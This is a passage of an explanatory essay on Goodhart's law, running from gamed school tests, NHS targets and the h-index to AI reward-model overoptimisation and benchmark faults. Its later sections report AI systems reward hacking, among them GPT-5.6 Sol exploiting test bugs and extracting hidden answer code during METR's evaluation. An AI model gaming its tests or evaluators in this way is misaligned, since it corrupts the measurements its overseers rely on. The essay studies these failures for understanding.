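Real optimisers also face limits that these models leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering an ignored attribute always frees resources for the ones the indicator includes. But a website that makes its users miserable may lose them and the advertising revenue they bring, so a system that pursues revenue has some reason to protect their well-being. Other people and unrelated events can also keep a system from pushing any attribute to its minimum, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on that. The theorems also describe only where the process ends, not how long the harm would take.

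Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective were harmless, and that developers could usually fix the objective afterwards. They also note that developers often stop training early and release systems that no longer learn. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective while people use it, but whether it behaves as if it did is an open question.

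The harmless cases are weaker evidence about more capable systems. In the example with one disastrous plan in a million, someone who had tested the system only up to a pressure of 10 would have found it better on average than no optimisation. Raising the pressure by another half would have lowered the average G from 0.57 to 0.08.

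## What happened when schools, hospitals and researchers were judged by numbers?

Suppose an education ministry starts to reward schools for their mathematics scores, and the average rises by 10 points in four years. Pupils may have learned more mathematics. But schools may also have cut science to make room for it, drilled pupils in one kind of question, or altered the answer sheets. The score would rise in all of these cases, so the rise doesn't show whether the policy worked.

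An *audit measure* can help distinguish between some of these possibilities. It measures the same property a second time, but no reward depends on the result, so nobody has a reason to inflate it. Here the ministry could give a sample of pupils another mathematics test with no consequences for their schools.

| Change on the rewarded test | Change on the audit test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
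| +10 | +10 | Pupils learned more mathematics |
| +10 | +3 | Most of the gain is specific to the rewarded test |
| +10 | 0 | All of the gain is specific to the rewarded test |
| +10 | −4 | Pupils know less mathematics than before |

To find out whether pupils had learned less science, the ministry would have to test science as well as running the audit test. To find out whether the reward caused a real gain in mathematics, which might have improved anyway, it would also have to compare its schools with similar schools that had no reward. Studies of real targets usually include only some of these checks, which explains much of the disagreement among them.

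### Tests as samples

A test can cover only a small sample of a subject, so Daniel Koretz, an expert on testing at Harvard, treats a score as an estimate of what a pupil knows of the whole subject.

Suppose a pupil knows 6,000 of the 10,000 words her school wants her to know. On a random test of 40 words, she would score about 60%, typically give or take 8 points. If her teacher finds out which words are on the test and teaches her the 16 or so she doesn't know, she will score 100%, but her vocabulary will have grown only from 60% of the list to 60.16%. She would still score about 60% on a second test with 40 other words.

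Teachers seldom know the exact questions, but past tests show them which topics and question formats come up, and they can concentrate on those. Koretz calls the result *score inflation*. In an interview with Education Week (2008), he described it as improvement on the familiar but not on the unfamiliar, and added that employers and universities won't rewrite their problems to match a state test. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz warns that matching the test to the curriculum isn't enough to prevent inflation. In the vocabulary example, the score is misleading even though all 40 words are on the school's own list.

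### An old test brought back

In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave 840 third-graders in 36 schools a test that their district had stopped using, to obtain an audit measure (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The district was large, urban and mostly poor, and it published its schools' results. It had used the old test, a commercial multiple-choice one, until 1986 and a similar test from 1987.

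The results are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is about one month of school.

| Result of the median school | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test, which then counted | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test, in its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, old test, which no longer counted | 3.8 | 3.4 |

By the district's own figures, mathematics scores improved by six months in three years. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 scored four months behind those in 1986. The two tests also used different national samples to define an average pupil. Correcting for this lowers the last mathematics figure to 3.7, six months below the result on the new test. The gap was a year or more at five schools, and over three years at one.

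Scores on the old test may have fallen because pupils in 1990 knew less than pupils in 1986, or because teachers' years of preparation for that test had already inflated the 1986 scores. These data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody gave the 1986 pupils an audit test.

The reading results are harder to interpret. Scores on the new test barely rose after 1987, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests after the correction, so there is little sign of inflation in the new reading scores. Yet reading scores on the old test showed the same four-month fall as mathematics scores. That would make sense if teachers had stopped preparing pupils for the old test and hadn't yet learned how to prepare them for the new one, but Koretz and colleagues treat it as an inconsistency.

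Pupils might also do badly on an audit test because they don't try. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a *parallel form* of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. This version had no consequences, but its results differed from the real test's by at most one month or two percentile points. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although practice on the real test could have offset its effect. The check also suggests that teachers weren't simply drilling the exact questions, since their pupils could answer new questions of the familiar kind but did worse when the test changed.

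Changes in the pupil population don't explain the result either. Scores on the old test tended to fall more in schools where minority enrolment rose (correlations of −0.24 to −0.31), but minority enrolment hardly changed on average over the four years.

The scores left out the mathematics that the new test didn't sample and skill at answering questions in other forms. Teachers probably neglected both, but test scores don't show what happens in lessons. The study also had no similar district that took the same two tests without pressure. Scores might drop after a change of test even where nobody is judged by them, because the new test is unfamiliar.

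*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, emphasizes such gaps. Its title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, and to a 1988 report that almost every American state claimed the same of its pupils. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores, and that the best-known study comes from an unnamed district with unnamed tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. The researchers had good reason for the secrecy, but it prevents anyone else from checking the district's figures.

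The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required American states to hold schools accountable for their test scores. Eduwonkette (2008) reports in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* that state scores then rose significantly more than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with low stakes. The national test doesn't cover exactly what each state teaches, so some gap might appear even if state scores weren't inflated.

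Koretz's interviewer at Education Week worried that the gap between poor pupils and others might seem to close while it stayed the same or even grew, because poor pupils' schools face more pressure to raise scores. The 1991 data did not support this, as scores on the old test fell no further in schools with more minority pupils or more pupils on free lunches than in other schools. But most schools in the sample had very high shares of both, so the comparison is of little use for judging how such schools differ from wealthy ones.

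### Altered answers in Chicago

Some teachers raise scores by changing their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, developed a way to detect this in the Chicago public schools, using Iowa Test scores from pupils in the third to seventh grades (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*).

Their method looks for an unexpected jump or fall in a classroom's scores, combined with a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. If each pupil has a 30% chance of getting each of five hard questions right, only about one in 400 should get all five. It would be almost impossible for ten pupils in a class of 25 to do so by luck.

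Each sign of cheating has innocent explanations. A very good teacher can produce a large gain in scores, and one who has just taught a difficult topic can produce a run of correct answers. But real learning should mostly last until the next year's test, while a gain from altered answers will not. A class with suspicious answers and a large gain followed by a fall is therefore much harder to explain without cheating.

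Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because changing a few scattered answers leaves little trace. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which suggests that the incentives were part of the cause.

In 2002 the Chicago school system used the method to choose classrooms for a closely supervised retest. Scores fell sharply in classrooms where the method had identified likely cheating, while classrooms with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains. The retest is an especially good audit measure because the same pupils took a similar test within weeks and nobody could tamper with the answers.

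If only one classroom in 20 cheated in Koretz's district, as in the Chicago estimate, cheating would barely affect the median school, yet most of the 36 schools did worse in mathematics on the old test. Cheating may have been more common there than in Chicago, but it would have had to be very widespread to produce the whole gap.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 2001 the government rated every National Health Service (NHS) trust in England from zero to three stars. A trust is an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. The government published the results, and managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how trusts responded.

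A target dating from 1996 was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some English trusts still managed only 40%. In 2002–03, when the target became a key part of trusts' star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. In Wales, which had no star ratings, the figure stayed near 50% (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*).

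Inspectors then looked at the individual response times. Normally, the number of calls declines gradually and somewhat unevenly as response times increase. Some trusts instead had a tall spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. The inspectors concluded that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

The distribution of recorded response times gives a rough idea of how much staff could raise a trust's result by changing the records. Suppose a trust answers 1,000 urgent calls, and the general pattern suggests that 70 responses should fall between eight and nine minutes, but only 30 are recorded there. Staff have then probably moved about 40 calls to under eight minutes, which raises the trust's result by 4 percentage points. To raise it from 40% to 70%, they would have to move 300 calls, most of which missed the target by much more than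 a minute.

Other ways of meeting the eight-minute target leave no spike in the recorded times. The rules were unclear about when the clock started, and a trust could take a minute off every recorded time by starting it a minute later. The share of emergency calls that trusts classified as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people in eight minutes. Crews would then actually reach people in towns sooner, but people in villages would wait longer.

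The target left out several things that trusts could change, including which calls counted and which areas got quick responses. Bevan and Hood showed that some trusts changed them, but could not tell how much of the national improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically checked the figures.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Another target covered how long patients spend in a hospital's accident and emergency department. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than four hours. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did, even though more people were using these departments. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that patients had become more satisfied.

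A survey of patients was used to check the official figures. For 2004–05, the official figures showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in the survey reported this. Patients may overestimate how long they waited, but if they did so equally each year, the change in their answers would still be informative. In the 2002–03 survey, 69% had reported leaving within four hours, so the survey also showed an improvement, although a smaller one than the official figures suggest.

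Some hospitals improved their figures in ways that did little for patients in general. Doctors reported that some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure they could treat them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Others met a separate 12-hour limit on finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

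The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from a target for new outpatient appointments. One hospital met it in its eye department by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and probably more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift away from unmeasured work.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) reached a much more favourable view of the four-hour target. They studied all 155 hospital trusts in England from 2003 to 2006 and looked for two kinds of side effect, which they call *effort substitution* (reducing effort on things that nobody measures) and *gaming* (making measured performance look better than it is). They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the side effects that others had predicted.

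The two studies used different kinds of evidence. Bevan and Hood collected cases from inspections, surveys of doctors and a parliamentary inquiry. Such cases can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across the country, where bad behaviour at ten trusts might hardly change the average. Their result also concerns only one target, whereas the blindness and the falsified ambulance times involved other targets. Both studies may therefore be right, and the four-hour target may have done little harm on average while the wider system did serious harm in some places.

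Other researchers have since found clear signs that the four-hour limit influenced decisions. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, reports that in 2011–13 more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline. This spike, unlike the one in ambulance times, could be mostly real, since staff can hurry to treat or admit a patient who has been there for three and a half hours.

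Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used that spike to estimate the target's effects. They worked out what the spread of waiting times would have been without a deadline and compared it with the actual one. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. They also found that it distorted medical decisions, because doctors admitted more patients to the wards, but that deaths among affected patients fell by an estimated 14%.

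Deaths are a useful check here because no one can lower them by writing down an earlier time. The researchers had no data from before the target, so their estimate depends on the curve they drew for a world without it. They think faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives. Deaths fell most among groups of patients whose waits fell most, but not among groups with more extra admissions. A VoxEU column about the study acknowledges that this last comparison doesn't establish a cause.

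A target can therefore distort behaviour and still do good. Some of the extra admissions may have been unnecessary and expensive, but a lower death rate could easily be worth that cost.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

The best comparison of places with and without a target is between England and Scotland, on waits for planned operations. They shared a health policy until 1999. After that Scotland made its own, and only England set strict targets for how long patients could wait for admission. England lowered the maximum in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to 6 months in December 2005.

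In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used *difference-in-differences*, subtracting the change in waits in Scotland from the change in England. If waits in the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, the remainder is the effect of the target. They compared 1997–99 with 2000–04 and left out the year in between.

Their estimates work out roughly as follows.

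| | Average wait | Wait exceeded by one patient in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Change in England, days | −4.5 | −21.0 |
| Change in Scotland, days | +8.2 | +34.4 |
| Estimated effect of the target, days | −12.7 | −55.4 |

Most of the estimated effect comes from waits growing in Scotland, so the result depends heavily on whether they would also have grown in England without the target. Some evidence suggests they would have. Trends in the two countries were similar before the policy, except among the longest waits, and Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such targets, later followed much the same course as Scotland. But if something specific to Scotland lengthened its waits after 1999, the method would overstate the effect of the English target.

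Hospitals could have shortened waits by treating fewer people or by neglecting other patients. Propper and colleagues found that planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, while emergency admissions and length of stay did not change. They found no sign that hospitals delayed urgent patients to treat those who had waited longest. Quality of care, which they measured mainly by death rates, did not fall and by some measures improved.

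Researchers did find some manipulation of waiting lists. The waiting-time target applied only to patients on an "active" list. A hospital could suspend a patient who was not ready for surgery, and the time spent suspended didn't count. It could also remove patients from the list. English hospitals under more pressure from the target suspended and removed more patients.

But suspensions can't explain the shorter waits in the table, because Propper and colleagues counted all the days between the decision to admit a patient and the admission, including any days of suspension. Removals are harder to rule out, because a patient who never gets the operation doesn't appear in these figures.

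Propper and colleagues agree with Bevan and Hood that gaming occurred. They differ on whether the improvement was real, mainly because Propper and colleagues had records of individual patients and a comparison country. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan himself (2009) answered no and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

Death rates are a crude measure of quality because most patients who receive poor care survive. The Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a study of 161 English trusts in which those with shorter waits had more patients return to hospital after discharge. Hospitals that need beds quickly may send some people home too soon. But patients at trusts with shorter waits also reported larger improvements in their health. The evidence on quality is therefore mixed, and the trusts may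 differ in many ways other than waiting times.

Later evidence suggests that the design of the target matters. A study of England's more recent 18-week target found that hospitals clustered around it (Medical Xpress, 2023). The researchers suggest that hospitals may choose whom to treat based on the target rather than clinical need, since they gain nothing by treating someone who has waited only briefly or has already passed 18 weeks. The clustering disappeared in 2020–22, when the pandemic left most hospitals unable to meet the target. This is good evidence that the target caused the clustering, though the study wasn't designed to examine motives.

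Propper and colleagues give a reason why the earlier targets might not have had this effect. When the limit falls every year, a hospital that lets patients wait until just before the current limit will have many patients over the next one, which doesn't happen when the limit is fixed.

### The h-index and scientific awards

A scientist has an *h-index* of h if h of her papers have at least h citations each. If her five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 3 citations, her h-index is 4. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities and funders now use it to decide whom to hire, promote and support.

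In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) checked the h-index against awards. They recorded the prizes, fellowships and academy memberships of 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics). About three-quarters had none. For each year since 1970 they ranked the researchers by h-index and by number of awards, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

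Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings by h-index and by awards agree, by comparing researchers in pairs. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, so the rankings agreed on about two pairs in three. By 2019 it had fallen to 0.00, so the h-index was no longer correlated with awards. Across the four fields and two citation databases, the average τ fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

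The average highly cited physicist in the data had 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 and 952 in 2019. The h-index gives every author full credit for every citation. Koltun and Hafner also tested *h-frac*, a variant that first divides a paper's citations by its number of authors.

| | Papers | Citations per paper | Authors per paper | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a huge collaboration | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
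| Head of a small group | 40 | 200 | 4 | 40 | 40 |

The average correlation with awards of h-frac, a version of the h-index that divides a paper's citations among its authors, did not decline between 1989 (0.28) and 2019 (0.32). Its ability to predict awards five years ahead was also stable, while that of the h-index fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014. Of the things the h-index leaves out, the one that changed was therefore the number of people who share the credit for a paper.

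It is less clear why the correlation in physics fell. Once careers depend on the h-index, scientists have a reason to put their names on more papers and to trade authorship with colleagues. But particle detectors take thousands of people to build and run, whether or not anyone counts citations, and the collaborations that run them list all their members on every paper. The largest of these experiments, at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, began producing results around 2010, when the correlation began to fall. Teams were also growing before the h-index existed, from 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 to 121 in 2004.

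Giant experiments can't be the whole explanation, because the h-index still declined strongly when Koltun and Hafner removed scientists who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper. They attribute this to a broader change in publishing habits, to which the reward for a high h-index may have contributed. But their data include no group of scientists whose careers didn't depend on the h-index, so they can't show how much that reward contributed. They also report a correlation of −0.97 between the average number of authors and how closely the h-index and h-frac agree. This confirms that having more authors per paper makes the two measures diverge, which almost follows from their definitions, but it doesn't explain why the number of authors changed.

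The choice of researchers may exaggerate the decline. Koltun and Hafner selected people who were highly cited at the end of the period and traced their records back in time. Someone can enter the list by doing outstanding work or by belonging to a huge collaboration, so the sample probably has a higher proportion of collaboration members than physics as a whole. The results were similar for the less cited half of the list, but even these researchers were among the most cited in their fields.

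Awards are also an imperfect check on scientific quality. They measure reputation, and committees often prefer to honour individuals. A Nobel Prize in physics can go to at most three people, so a brilliant member of a team of 3,000 is unlikely to win one. Part of the h-index's decline may reflect how committees treat large teams. If so, dividing citations by the number of authors would bring h-frac closer to the committees' preferences without necessarily making it a better measure of good science.

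The evidence that h-frac works, which divides credit for a paper among its authors, also comes from a period when hardly anyone was judged by it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in 1981 for dividing credit because it would deter people from adding names that didn't belong on a paper. It would also give a senior scientist a reason to leave off a junior colleague who did belong, since each missing name increases everyone else's share. Koltun and Hafner found that several of the physicists with the highest h-frac work in teams, with an average of four to six authors per paper, and concluded that the measure doesn't discourage collaboration. But those physicists had no reason to consider h-frac when choosing their co-authors.

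## What do experiments with AI systems show?

Researchers who train AI systems can start many copies of a system from the same point and set the optimisation pressure on each, but nobody could run England's ambulance service through the same year both with and without the eight-minute target. The researchers can sometimes also calculate exactly the property that an indicator is meant to measure, because they defined it with a formula, whereas nobody had a complete measure of what the pupils in Koretz's district had learned.

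### Scores that rise while quality falls

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. The property being measured is what people would prefer, and the reward model's score is the indicator, or "proxy". Researchers would need a huge number of human judgements to see how the two differ.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of humans. Its score, which they called the gold score, was the property G. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for up to 90,000 pairs of answers, then optimized for the smaller models' scores.

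The researchers optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by how far the system's answers had moved from its original ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed these curves closely:

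best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast G improves at first, and β describes how strongly further pressure undoes the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives the following results.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
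| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a result only 7% below the best, and it would take 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n applies only weak pressure because every answer still comes from the original system. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each adjustment builds on the last one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only for n up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall in the gold score less severe, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The larger of two systems gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

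In these experiments, penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from that behaviour, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall, because selection still helps under such error. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and training then pushes answers to lengths at which longer is no longer better. They didn't rule out heavy-tailed errors as another cause.

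The gold score is only a stand-in for human judgement. The gold model and the proxies had the same basic design, so they may have missed the same flaws. Any flaw that people would notice but the gold model missed does not appear in the results. The systems were also too weak to manipulate their scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expect that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

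### How often does the true reward fall?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. They defined both the true reward and the proxy, so they could measure the true reward directly. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, then optimized the proxy more strongly step by step.

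The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This figure counts every drop, however small, and depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems. But it does show that an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall.

Their explanation is geometric. We can picture everything the agent could do as a solid with flat faces, and each reward as the direction in which that reward rises. If the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Once the agent reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

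Suppose a robot collects bags of rubbish and waters plants. Collecting a bag uses two units of charge, watering a plant uses one, and the battery holds ten. People value each collected bag and each watered plant equally, but the proxy counts only bags.

| Stage | Bags (M) | Plants | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Battery fully used | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| End | 5 | 0 | 5 |

As long as the battery has spare charge, more bags don't mean fewer plants. After that, each extra bag costs two plants.

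A small change in the proxy can reverse the outcome. If each plant counts as 0.4 of a bag, the robot still ends with five bags and no plants, but at 0.6 it ends with ten plants and no bags, the best possible result. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar threshold in their own example, where the agent switched to a different final behaviour once the angle between the rewards became large enough.

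They derived a stopping rule from this picture. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy gains less, per unit of movement, than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. The robot's two rewards are 45 degrees apart, so the threshold is 0.71 of the fastest rate. Before the battery runs out, the proxy rises at the full rate. Trading plants for bags raises it at only 0.45 of that rate, so the rule stops the robot at a G of 7.

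The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss occurs because the rule guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many under which further training would have helped. About four in five experiments had no drop, so the protection was often unnecessary. The rule also requires knowing θ, and it may give no protection if the true angle is larger than assumed.

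### Later experiments

Many developers now train a system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fits these methods. The researchers judged quality by how often another AI model, GPT-4, preferred the system's answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so padding can't fully explain it.

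*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) surveys much of the later work on *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues propose that it arises because evaluators reduce complex human aims to simple scores. A valid proof and an invented argument may then get the same score, and training pushes the system towards whichever is easier to produce. The system may exploit surface features such as length, invent plausible reasoning, take advantage of an AI judge's weaknesses, or tamper with the test itself.

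Wang and colleagues call it "a structural guarantee" that quality will eventually decline when developers optimise a compressed objective. Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues contradict this, since quality did not decline with most of the imperfect proxies they tested. A survey of failures can show how varied they are, but not how often training avoids them.

New human judgements can delay the fall. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. The survey reports that Wolf and others also found diminishing gains from repeated rounds in later experiments. But the amount of data limits how far a system can safely move in any round. According to the theoretical paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward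 optimization* (2026), earlier studies often took the proxy as given and didn't examine how much movement its data could support.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked the correlation between proxy and truth during training. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The table shows the results on 320 test questions.

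| Share of all questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answered wrongly | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| Correct minus wrong | 10.0% | 3.5% |

The model mostly stopped giving answers. It had instructions to put the answer at the end, and the program cut off each response at 256 tokens. As responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250, they left little room for an answer. The token limit worked like the teacher's ten hours, because the reward was for length, and the extra length took up space needed for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

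The reward was not based on correctness, and as expected, the correlation between the two was close to zero throughout training, ending at −0.02. There was therefore hardly any link for training to weaken.

Their measure of truth also didn't distinguish random guessing from not answering. During training they gave the model 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A model that guesses at random and one that never answers both average zero, so the average score stayed almost the same while the share of questions answered correctly fell sharply. The study used one model and one training run, and it doesn't show whether the model's legal reasoning changed. About 66% of the answers the model still gave were correct, up from 56%, but it gave only about 35 answers.

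### Scores that depend on how the test is run

The tests that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems also reduce many dimensions to one number. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

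GPT-5.6 Sol often raised its results by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
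| Counted as successes | Over 270 | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a system does a task as instructed. But a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the system can pass by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which made the interval enormous. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

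In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for a newer model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

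| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each harness has a legitimate use. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing scores across harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

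OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when engineers kept the model's reasoning and condensed old history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the company's claim that such settings matter a great deal.

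### Faulty tests of coding ability

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system has to change the code so that it passes tests the system can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had often failed to solve. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

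Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass those problems and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The model with the best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the faulty problems might account for most of its remaining gap to 100%.

A system can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that named a required setting. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, including its own, and got each to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so the total score doesn't show how much either affected it.

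OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%.

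If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken tasks, because the sound ones can contribute at most 70. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

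OpenAI sells coding systems and may benefit if people blame low scores on the test. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, also found many faults and classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, though it doesn't count tests that are too easy to pass.

### Gamed, leaked or wrong from the start

All these scores can mislead, but not for the same reason.

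| Fault | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective gamed in training | Training rewards a score, and the system learns to raise it without improving the property | The gap between score and property grows as training continues |
| Leaked test | The system has seen the questions or answers | The score falls on new questions of the same kind |
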